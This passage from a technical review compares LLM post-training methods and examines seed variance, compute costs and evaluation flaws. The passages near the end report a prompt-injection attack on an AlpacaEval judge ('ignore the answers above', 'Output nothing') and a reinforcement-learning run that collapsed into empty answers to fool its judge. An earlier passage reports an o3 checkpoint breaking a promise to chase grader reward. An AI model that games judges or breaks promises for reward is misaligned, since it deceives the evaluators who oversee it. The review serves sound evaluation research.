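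Equal numbers of trials also use different amounts of compute. If a PPO run takes six times as much compute as a DPO run, the compute for 27 DPO trials covers only four or five PPO trials. A comparison with equal compute would therefore favour DPO more than this one did. Neither rule is always correct. A large laboratory that will tune its chosen method thoroughly should compare methods at their best, while a small team with a fixed budget should compare the results each method can achieve within that budget.

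A bigger problem for readers interested in DPO's low cost is that Spangher and colleagues used an online version, which collects new preferences during training. This version has to generate rollouts, which ordinary DPO avoids, so its scores do not show how well the cheaper ordinary version would have done.

### Direct alignment losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared only direct alignment algorithms (DPO and its relatives). These cost similar amounts, since they all process the same two responses per prompt and differ mainly in whether they need a reference model. If one produced better results than the others, choosing it would therefore add almost no cost.

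The methods give each response a score s(x, y) computed from the model's own probabilities. In DPO, this is the log of the response's probability relative to the reference model. ORPO and ASFT, two methods that need no reference model, use the log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), instead. The methods also differ in how they turn scores into a loss. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses:

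$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s(x,y_w) - \beta\, s(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pointwise loss pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta\, s(x,y_l)\big)$$

If β is 1 and the two scores are 3 and 1, the pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the gap is unchanged and the pairwise loss stays at 0.13, but the pointwise loss drops to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore rewards the model for shifting all the scores for a prompt together, even when this doesn't improve the ranking.

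To compare the methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave them all the same SFT stage and the same kind of β. ORPO and ASFT originally had neither, because they combined SFT and preference training in one stage. Adding a separate SFT stage raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate from 14.8% to 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to general instructions. DPO's win rate was about the same, at 23.4%.

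They then tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with up to four learning rates, and reported each method's best results. The table gives win rates for Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B and for ArenaHard, a judged benchmark of difficult user requests, with Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show average scores on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba.

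| Method | Loss | Summaries, 3B | ArenaHard, 8B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
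| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Seven of the eight methods score within 2.4 points of each other on summaries. On ArenaHard, the pairwise methods average 20.1 and the pointwise methods 15.3, and every pairwise method outscores every pointwise one. Of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, this split gives the largest difference on every metric for the 8B model (p = 1/70, or 0.014). This p-value would be weaker evidence if the researchers had first noticed the pattern in these same scores, but the groups also separate completely with Mistral 7B and in the 14B mathematics results. Within the pairwise group, the ArenaHard scores span only 2.5 points and each is uncertain by about two points either way, so they don't reliably rank the four methods.

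Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to shift scores that already rank correctly. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity for this not to matter. On a task that is very hard for the model, neither kind of loss works well, so the difference should appear only at intermediate difficulty. They tested this explanation with tiny artificial networks, using 1,000 seeds per configuration, and report that the results support it. Whether the same happens in an 8-billion-parameter model is still uncertain.

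The sweeps also show that comparing methods without tuning them can be misleading. With β fixed at 1, ASFT's win rate on summaries was 43.4 points lower than after tuning, and only about eight points above SFT's. After tuning, the best and worst methods differed by 5.4 points. DPO's best β was 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B but 0.1 with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics, so a value published for one model may work poorly for another.

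Even here the searches were unequal. SimPO got one learning rate with Llama 3.1 8B, while the Qwen experiments tried 13 values of β for ORPO and six for DPO. Extra trials tend to raise a method's best score even if the added settings are no better, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be lucky. If chance moved each score by about one point, the best of ORPO's 52 trials would exceed its true value by about 2.3 points on average, and the best of DPO's 24 by about 1.9. That difference is small, and DPO did at least as well as ORPO despite having fewer trials. The advantage of pairwise methods also doesn't depend on single lucky settings, because with Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise method's three best AlpacaEval 2 scores had a higher average than any pointwise method's.

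With only 5–10% of the 207,865 SFT examples, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data AlpacaEval 2 scores, so developers can use less SFT data whichever loss they choose.

### One codebase at four model sizes

Li's study, a single-author preprint from March 2026, covers more model sizes with much less compute. It includes about 240 training runs and took about 235 H100 GPU-hours. Li started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and implemented all the methods in one codebase, so that runs without rollouts differed only in their loss function. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of responses the models had generated.

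The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. KTO trains on single responses marked good or bad. SGRPO is Li's name for GRPO with a loss computed token by token.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
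| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5B, online reinforcement learning came first and SimPO last, 19.3 points behind. At 7B, SimPO came first and SFT last. Li calls this a complete inversion caused by model size and recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above, at least with LoRA. The table does not provide enough support for either the inversion or the recommendation.

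SGRPO ranked first, but that result covers only one version of online reinforcement learning. Li also tried two GRPO variants that work on whole responses. At 1.5B they scored 39.6 and 5.2, and the second was clearly a failed run. Li reports no online method at 3B or 7B because each of those runs needed two GPUs, so it is unknown whether SGRPO would have kept its lead over SimPO at 7B.

SimPO's poor results at small sizes may come from its settings. Its loss gives the preferred response better-than-even odds only if that response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by more than γ/β. Li set γ to 0.5 and β to 0.1, so the required lead is 5, which means the average token of the preferred response must be about 148 times as probable as that of the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept γ/β at 0.5 for Llama, as SimPO's developers recommend, which requires a factor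 of only 1.65. Their best ratio for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.8. Unless Li's code defines γ differently from the formula in the paper, the required lead was about ten times the recommended one.

The 7B column is weak evidence for any ranking. Each score effectively comes from a single run, because a software fault made runs with different seeds identical. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO is also not much larger than the noise expected from 1,319 questions, and SimPO falls to fourth of the five methods when answers are parsed more leniently. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B with different training data, and it had the lowest GSM8K score of their eight methods, at 78.9% compared with 83.0% for DPO. Their experiment differs from Li's in several ways, but it does not support a general preference for SimPO at 7B.

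The 7B runs also differed from the main runs at smaller sizes in both model size and training method, since they all used LoRA while the main runs trained every weight. To separate the two effects, Li repeated three methods at 3B with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0 instead of 18.4, and SimPO's score did not change. DPO's score changed by 1.6 points, less than the four-point difference between its two runs with full training. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the inversion, though Li lacked the resources for full training at 7B, which would have settled the question.

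Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method at every model size, but the methods may need different rates. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 6 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT, six times the highest rate they tried for preference training afterwards. Li's runs don't show whether SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7B because it has little to offer a model that already scores 75.8%, or because the learning rate was too low for the model to learn much.

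The same question applies to Li's largest experiment, in which Li trained 20 versions of DPO at 1.5B with five runs each. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8%, and the others ranged from SimPO's 38.2% to ORPO's 53.9%. After a correction for testing many variants, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, though this does not establish that the rest are equal to it. Li used what the paper describes as each method's published defaults, reasoning that most practitioners would do the same. The results are therefore useful for choosing a variant to run untuned, but they show much less about how well each loss can perform when tuned, since tuning β alone moved ASFT by 43 points on summaries.

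Li also tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The spread among five methods was 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 on GSM8K, with SFT first at 27.0% and DPO last at 26.5%. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the spread was 0.47 points, and no method changed the starting model's average by more than 0.3 points. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

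This is useful to a developer who trains a model on one task and uses it on others. But none of these models was trained on competition problems, and grade-school exercises may not have taught them anything that helps with harder ones, whichever algorithm was used. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a broader set of mathematics problems, the models from their eight methods scored between 45.9% and 50.1% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 36.7% for SFT alone. The methods can therefore differ on hard problems when the training covers them.

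Li's compute results put costs beside the GSM8K gains. SGRPO ran on two GPUs and the other methods on one.

| Model | Method | GPU-hours | Points gained | GPU-hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | SFT or DPO | 0.07 | 14.4 | 0.005 |
| 0.5B | SGRPO | 6.1 | 12.9 | 0.47 |
| 1.5B | SFT | 0.23 | 23.2 | 0.010 |
| 1.5B | DPO | 0.33 | 17.9 | 0.018 |
| 1.5B | SGRPO | 2.8 | 26.8 | 0.10 |
| 7B | SimPO | 5.5 | 10.0 | 0.55 |
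| 7B | DPO | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.75 |
| 7B | SFT | 5.5 | 0.6 | 9.2 |

At 0.5B, SGRPO cost far more than SFT and scored lower, so SFT is the better choice. At 1.5B, Li describes SGRPO as about six times as expensive as SFT, but this compares elapsed time. SGRPO ran on two GPUs, so it used 12 times as many GPU-hours. The table's last column divides total GPU-hours by the total gain over the starting model. A developer who could have used SFT instead should count only the extra 2.6 GPU-hours and the extra 3.6 points, or about 0.7 GPU-hours per point, seven times the figure in the table. At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is only about $2 a point, though the ratio would matter more with a larger model.

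Model size doesn't explain some of the training times behind this table. SGRPO took 183 minutes on the 0.5B model and 84 on the 1.5B model. SFT took 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 at 7B, 27 times as long for a model a little over twice the size. Differences in response length, memory use or software could be responsible. The 7B costs in particular are not a reliable forecast for other systems.

### Whether small models predict large ones

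Developers who use cheap experiments on small models to choose a method may pick the wrong one for larger models. In Xu and colleagues' programming results, PPO was 0.6 points worse than SFT at 7B, 2.7 points better at 13B and 5.8 points better at 34B. A developer who tested only the 7B model would have seen a near-tie and sensibly chosen SFT, giving up almost six points at 34B.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found something similar with losses that require about the same compute. Pairwise and pointwise methods were hard to tell apart with the 3B Llama model but differed clearly with the 8B one. On mathematics, their results overlapped at 7B and differed at 14B. Model size doesn't fully explain this, because on general instructions the methods already differed with the 7B Mistral and 8B Llama models. When methods nearly tie, the task may be too hard or too easy for that model to reveal a difference.

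Differences in tuning can also look like an effect of model size. Li used the same settings at every size, so a method's rank may have changed because those settings suited it better at one size than at another. Gorbatovski and colleagues retuned most methods at each size, so their evidence for a size effect is stronger, although the change they found was smaller.

None of these five studies compared the methods on a model with more than 34 billion parameters, and Spangher and colleagues tested only at 2 billion. Li advises developers to check a method at the size they intend to deploy. This advice is sound but expensive to follow. If one method costs six times as much as another, running both once at full size costs seven times as much as running the cheaper one, even before any tuning. That is more than the cost of using the expensive method without the check. The check can save money only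 if the developer will reuse the answer for several later models.

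## How much scores change when the same training is repeated

Most of the comparisons so far use only one training run per method, or very few. Researchers who repeated the same training with different seeds found very different amounts of variation. In one study the standard deviation among runs was 4.4 percentage points (pp), and in another it was about 0.5 pp or less.

### How identical settings produce different models

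With LoRA, two runs with different random seeds can differ from the first update, even if both begin with the same batch of examples. The matrix B starts at zero, so the first update changes only B, and the direction of that change depends on the random values in A.

A run that trains every weight begins from the existing model, so it has no random starting values. The order of the data still affects the result, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Most runs also lower the learning rate towards the end, which gives the last examples less influence than those in the middle.

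GPU arithmetic can make results differ even when the seed is the same. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, sometimes in a different order from run to run, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format cannot represent 257. Adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two ones together first gives 258. Programs usually compute long sums in a more precise format, so real discrepancies are much smaller, but they can still change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

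Reinforcement learning amplifies such differences because the model trains on its own responses. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and GRPO samples four responses. The chance that all four fail is 66%, and when they do, their rewards provide no training signal. If one run happens to find a correct answer early and its success rate rises to 20%, that chance falls to 41%. A second run with the same settings may take much longer to find its first correct answer.

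### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted models to reason in Greek when asked a question in Greek. They used SFT on about 60,000 examples to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters for each token. Accuracy on a 1,000-question Greek test of mathematics, commonsense and logic barely changed. They blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more datasets before they repeated one configuration with only the seed changed.

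| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line | Length of reasoning (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

The scores from the three runs span 7.7 points. The largest effect Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting from a single pair of runs was 6.3 points, and they withdrew or corrected several conclusions. If the true standard deviation is 4.4, two runs of the same recipe will differ by at least 6.3 points about 31% of the time. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true value is 2.3, two runs will differ by that much only about 5% of the time.

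The same noise weakens their claim that choosing training examples carefully "does nothing". A model trained on 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning scored 69.5, and one trained on a random sample of the same size scored 69.0. With a standard deviation of 4.4, comparing one run of each could easily miss a real advantage of several points.

If the three subjects count equally, the 20.6-point drop in logic between seeds 42 and 43 accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost overall. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score is the average of the accuracies on these three classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a change of seed that cut one model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not affect the other two classes. That is enough to lower the logic score by 22 points and the overall average by about 7.5. The model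 answered "unknown" where it had previously answered "true", which they interpret as a change in how it tends to answer, not in its ability to reason.

Some other behaviour was much steadier. All three models reasoned in Greek almost without exception, though Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that a measure already at its maximum has little room to vary. They consider the length of the reasoning better evidence, but it varied by about 14% across the runs, proportionally more than accuracy. Length is still a usable measure because training changed it so much from the original model's median of 1,010 words. The share of answers without the requested final line, also a measure of behaviour, ranged from 3% to 41%.

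One difference in accuracy persisted across repeated runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained six models only on examples with written-out reasoning and put nine others through a second stage that included ordinary conversations. The six averaged 73.6 and the nine 66.7, and the model from the first group scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. Only about 4 of the 5,005 ways of dividing 15 runs into groups of six and nine would give a difference this large (p = 0.0008). However, the runs used several versions of the training data, and comparing only runs with the same version gives much weaker evidence (p = 0.125). With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the recipe with the second stage scored higher, but each recipe was run only once.

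### Reinforcement learning and safety scores

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B when to speak up in a group conversation and when to stay silent. The study trained one model with a reward only for correct decisions, and another with an added bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. On macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives speaking and silence equal weight, the original model scored 0.536, the model rewarded only for correct decisions scored 0.520, and the model with the bonus scored 0.549.

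With one training run each, the first reward seems to have made the model worse and the second to have made it better. Mendi and Bent then repeated the training with one of their objectives under different seeds. Those runs varied enough to account for the differences among the three models, so they treat all three as equally good. Their test was also small, since the error rates they report imply that only 38 of its 400 decision points called for speaking up, of which the accuracy-trained model missed 15 and the other missed 18.

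Safety scores can also change when training is repeated. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained two small models on each of two datasets, each containing about 14,600 ordinary instructions with answers and nothing about safety. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and used a judge to determine the share it fulfilled.

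The widest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through one dataset. Depending on the seed, it fulfilled 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Typical gaps were smaller. The responses also appear to have been sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the gap may be random variation in the answers. Fraser and colleagues found that even the same fixed model's score changed noticeably when they reran the test. Training raised the harmfulness score in every case, but the size of the increase, which a developer would need to compare two training methods' effects on safety, was not reliable.

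### Studies with little variation

Repeated runs can also agree closely. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competitive programming problems. They varied the size of the test inputs used for the reward, since a slow program can pass when its inputs are small. They repeated the training for three of these rewards, with three seeds each. After 6,000 steps, models rewarded on small inputs solved 61.7% of problems (standard deviation 0.5), and models rewarded on all inputs solved 61.6% (standard deviation 0.2). For a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0.

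Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the nine runs here are consistent. Pooling them gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.1 points, well below the lower limit of 2.3 in the Greek study, so the difference between the two studies is probably real.

The solve rate was steady across repeated runs, but the way the models failed varied somewhat. On hard problems, 49.0% of the programs from models rewarded on all inputs gave wrong answers or crashed, with a standard deviation of 3.3. For models rewarded on small inputs, the figure was 37.5%, but 17.3% of their programs ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7% for models rewarded on all inputs. The two rewards led to equal scores, but the repeated runs showed that they reliably produced models with different faults.

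*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reinforcement learning methods and SFT, with five seeds each, on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search engine. The percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven benchmarks, had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.8 points for each reinforcement learning method and 0.7 for SFT. On the smallest benchmark, which has 125 questions, the standard deviation was 2.2 to 2.8 points, or about three questions.

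Averaging over benchmarks removes only some of this noise. If the scores of AutoRefine, one of the reinforcement learning methods, had varied independently across the seven benchmarks, their average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. It was actually 0.8, which suggests that some runs were a little better on the benchmarks in general. Adding more benchmarks would not remove that part of the variation.

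Narrow error bars don't always mean that repeated training gives similar results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims about what its grader rewards. A late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise in order to finish the task 87% of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they claimed that it rewards honesty. The error bars, roughly four points either way, reflect evaluation noise across about 300 responses per condition. They would be just as narrow if a second round of fine-tuning gave a very different model. The 78-point gap is far larger than any seed effect described here, so it probably isn't due to chance variation in training. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures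 were 40% and 24%, so repeating the fine-tuning would be more useful there.

### Why some results vary more than others

Neither the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning nor model size explains the pattern. The Greek models with the widest spread were trained with SFT, and although Ma and colleagues suggest that SFT is generally steadier, their figures of 0.7 and 0.8 are too close to show it. The 32-billion-parameter programming model was steadier than the 7-billion one, but the Greek model was larger than both in total parameters.

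The metric is a more likely cause of the variation. A small change in a model's weights can change its score a lot if many of its answers are close to the boundary between two outcomes, such as "true" and "unknown", complying and refusing, or the right format and the wrong one. Li's 3-billion-parameter models are another example. The starting model scored 10.7% when its answers had to follow a strict format and 62.9% when they didn't. Under the strict rule, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Zheng and colleagues' metric was less sensitive to small changes because they ran each program against tests and averaged ten attempts at every problem.

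Developers can check this explanation without training anything by rescoring the saved answers from each seed with a more lenient rule for reading them. If the runs then get similar scores, most of the variation was in the format of the answers.

The training may also matter. The Greek runs had fewer than 2,000 updates, while the programming runs had thousands more and very small learning rates, which could average out the effects of data order. The Greek model was also a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Small changes might alter that routing, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this increases the variation. The studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

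### When changing the seed changes nothing

A spread of exactly zero usually points to a software fault. PyTorch, the library that most researchers use for training, has a component called DistributedSampler that shuffles the training examples and divides them among GPUs. Its seed is 0 unless the program sets another. Li's program never passed the training seed to it, so every run used the examples in the same order. Runs that trained all the weights on fixed data had no other source of randomness. For example, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.18% with each of the seeds 42, 123 and 456.

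After the repair, three DPO runs averaged 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61. The fault had given all the earlier runs the same order, which happened to raise DPO's score by about two points. SFT's score fell by only 0.3 points after the repair, from 54.66% to 54.36%. SFT's measured lead over DPO therefore grew from 3.5 points to 5.3.

At 7 billion parameters, Li used LoRA, and SFT, DPO and SimPO again gave identical scores with different seeds. The sampler can't be the whole reason, because different seeds should also have given the adapter's matrix A different random starting values. Apparently the seed wasn't used to initialize the adapter either.

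A developer can detect such faults in a few minutes by starting two runs with different seeds and comparing the loss on the first few batches. If the losses match to the last digit, the seed isn't affecting the training. Recording which examples are in each batch shows whether the order changes, and comparing the adapters' starting values checks the initialization. Running one seed twice shows how much variation comes from the hardware or from random choices the seed doesn't control. Readers of a paper can look for standard deviations of exactly zero. A nonzero value doesn't rule out the fault, since one of Li's faulty sets, IPO on the smallest model, scored 34.65% twice and 34.19% once.

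It is less clear whether the fault affected Li's 100 runs of DPO variants. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds and attributes this to the sampler. Yet accuracy varied across seeds for every variant, with standard deviations from 0.60 to 5.13 points. These results are hard to reconcile, because the test always used the most probable token, so identical models should have given identical answers. Four of the methods also appear among the repaired runs, so their results can be compared.

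| Method | Repaired, 3 runs (%) | Variant study, 5 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.24 ± 0.22 | 52.36 ± 0.75 |
| KTO | 51.15 ± 1.77 | 50.48 ± 2.11 |
| DPO | 49.08 ± 0.61 | 49.76 ± 2.27 |
| SimPO | 38.67 ± 1.78 | 38.23 ± 2.12 |

The averages agree within 0.7 points, and DPO's is far from the 51.18% of the faulty runs. The accuracies in the variant study therefore seem to come from runs that really differed, at least for these four methods. DPO's standard deviation is almost four times as large in one column as in the other, but with so few runs this could be chance. The ratio of the two variances is about 14 and would need to exceed 39 to be significant at the 5% level.

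The spread in DPO's scores affects Li's conclusion that no variant beats DPO. ORPO's 4.1-point lead had a p-value of 0.013, which missed the threshold of 0.0026 that Li set to allow for testing 19 variants. Adding the three repaired DPO runs to the original five raises ORPO's lead to 4.4 points and lowers the p-value to below 0.001. This assumes that the two sets of runs used otherwise identical code. It also assumes that ORPO's five runs saw the data in different orders, which is uncertain given the identical losses. The evidence against ORPO is weaker than Li's summary suggests, and five new runs of each method with a working seed would be a better test.

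### When one run can be enough

Repeating a large run takes a lot of compute. Each of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs without tools took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 11,300 GPU-hours. Developers therefore have a good reason to look for signs of reliability within a single run. They might argue that if the score hardly changes over the last several checkpoints, the training has settled and another run would end with about the same score.

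But averaging the last k checkpoints of one run gives a score with variance

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{checkpoint}}^2}{k}$$

where σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_checkpoint the standard deviation among checkpoints of the same run. (The formula treats the checkpoints as independent, which is generous.) Stable checkpoints make only the second term small. The programming runs were steady both within and between seeds, so one run would have given the right answer there, but it took repeated runs to establish this.

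A better argument for relying on a single run is that earlier repeats of the same set-up varied little. If those repeats had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two single runs of equally good methods would differ by more than 1.4 points only about 5% of the time, so a three-point gap would be convincing. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the same 5% threshold would be about 12 points. Developers should measure the spread separately for each method because it may differ between them. On the same model and data, Li's repaired runs had standard deviations from 0.22 for IPO to 1.78 for SimPO, but three runs of each are too few to establish that the methods differ in stability.

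It is worth checking that the evaluation is large enough before paying to repeat the training with more seeds. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs, mentions a ranking from 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500. More training runs would have been an expensive way to address that problem.

### Reporting the best seed

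Some developers train with several seeds and keep the best model, as the Tülu 3 team did for its SFT models. This makes sense for a release, but the best model's score overstates what the method usually achieves. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. In the Greek study, reporting only the best of the three seeds would have given 76.4 instead of the average of 73.8.

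A comparison is unfair if one method gets several seeds and the other gets one. Reporting the average for both and counting every run in the cost is fairer. A developer using a cheap method can still sensibly train several seeds and keep the best. If the method costs a sixth as much as the other, six runs cost the same as one run of the other method. With a standard deviation of two points across seeds, the best of the six would score about 2.5 points above the cheap method's average, which could make up for a small disadvantage. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain would be only about 0.6 points.

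These gains assume that the developer can tell which model is best. With a noisy evaluation, the developer will sometimes pick a model that was lucky on the test, so they should choose the seed on one set of questions and report its score on another. Choosing a seed also optimizes only what the evaluation measures. The seed with the best mathematics score could have a good or bad safety score, and Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that this can matter.

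## What the evaluation scores miss or distort

Repeating the training shows whether a score is stable, but a stable score can still be misleading. An evaluation can show a gap between two equally good models, for example because one writes longer answers and the judge favours length. It can also give equal scores to models that differ in quality, because the test is too easy, has little to do with the training, or relies on a judge that makes many mistakes. These errors can lead a developer to pay for an expensive method that adds nothing, or to believe that a cheap method works as well as a better, more expensive one.

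### Length, style and empty answers

Language-model judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers and certain writing styles. Training can easily exploit this, because a model can learn to write at length on any subject. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) rewarded models for long answers to factual questions, and in all eight runs the models also wrote longer answers to new questions.

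AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length between the two answers, then calculates the expected win rate if the lengths were equal. The correction is only as accurate as the regression's estimate of the effect of length, and it doesn't adjust for other features of style. In a 2024 post on Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, one of Ivison's co-authors wrote that the PPO models from their comparison scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still extremely wordy.

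*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an answer with no content can win. The team submitted "null models", programs that return the same text for every prompt, to AlpacaEval 2. Texts containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. The team then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above and a new task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. Since these were identical, the judge tended to pick the one listed first, which the text had labelled as the null model's.

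A worthless answer had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Adding a prefix found by automated search raised that to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Without length control, the win rate with the prefix was 76.9%, so the correction added almost ten points because the answer was short.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that text, but it can produce simpler tricks. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge responses against reference answers during reinforcement learning. The model being trained collapsed into writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

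The team then tried ten such empty responses on other judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Training a judge with 20,000 additional examples of empty opening sentences, all labelled as incorrect, reduced its error rate on these responses to almost zero. Newer judges may reject these particular texts, but submitting a few constant answers to a judge before using it to compare methods costs very little.

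### Answer format

Tests with a single correct answer don't need a judge, but a program still has to find the answer in the response. Li scored the GSM8K mathematics responses with two rules. The strict rule accepts a number only if it follows a set marker, while the lenient rule takes the last number in the response. The scores below come from the original runs, before Li repaired the seed fault.

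| Model | Strict rule (%) | Lenient rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before Li's training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3B, whether training appears to have helped depends on the scoring rule. SFT gained 7 points under the strict rule and lost 19 under the lenient one. At 7B, SimPO led SFT by 9.4 points under the strict rule but by only 0.7 under the lenient rule, where DPO came first. Most of SimPO's apparent advantage over SFT therefore came from how it presented its answers.

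The lenient rule can also understate mathematical ability. It marks a response wrong if the model gives the right answer and then writes another number, which is how SimPO could score higher under the strict rule than under the lenient one. The 3B models may have lost points this way after training, so reading some of their responses would help show whether training damaged their arithmetic.

The right rule depends on how people will use the model. If a program will read the answers, a missing marker is a real failure. But a developer may be able to fix it with a clearer prompt, which costs much less than changing the training method.

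*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the prompt on BFCL, a benchmark in which models call software tools. Formatting a conversation with the model's own template, instead of pasting the whole history into one message, raised scores on multi-turn tasks by about 6 to 8 points. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt improved a 4-billion-parameter model by at least as much as the gains usually credited to reinforcement learning. If two training methods are tested with different prompts, one could therefore seem much better because of its prompt alone.

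### Tests that can't show a difference

A test that is too easy or too hard can hide a difference between two training methods, because both models get most of the questions right or most of them wrong. Suppose both models always answer 900 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly and always fail another 60. Only the remaining 40 can distinguish them, so a method that raises the success rate on those 40 from 50% to 75% raises the overall score by just one point. The three-billion-parameter models that Gorbatovski and colleagues trained to summarize Reddit posts probably had little room left to improve their scores, since most methods had win rates of around 91%.

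A test can also miss differences between methods because it has little to do with the training. In Li's results, the methods' scores on general reasoning benchmarks were nearly as close together at 7B as at 1.5B, with only 0.7 points between them and every average within about half a point of the starting model's. This is good evidence that training on arithmetic didn't damage general reasoning, but poor evidence that the methods are equally good.

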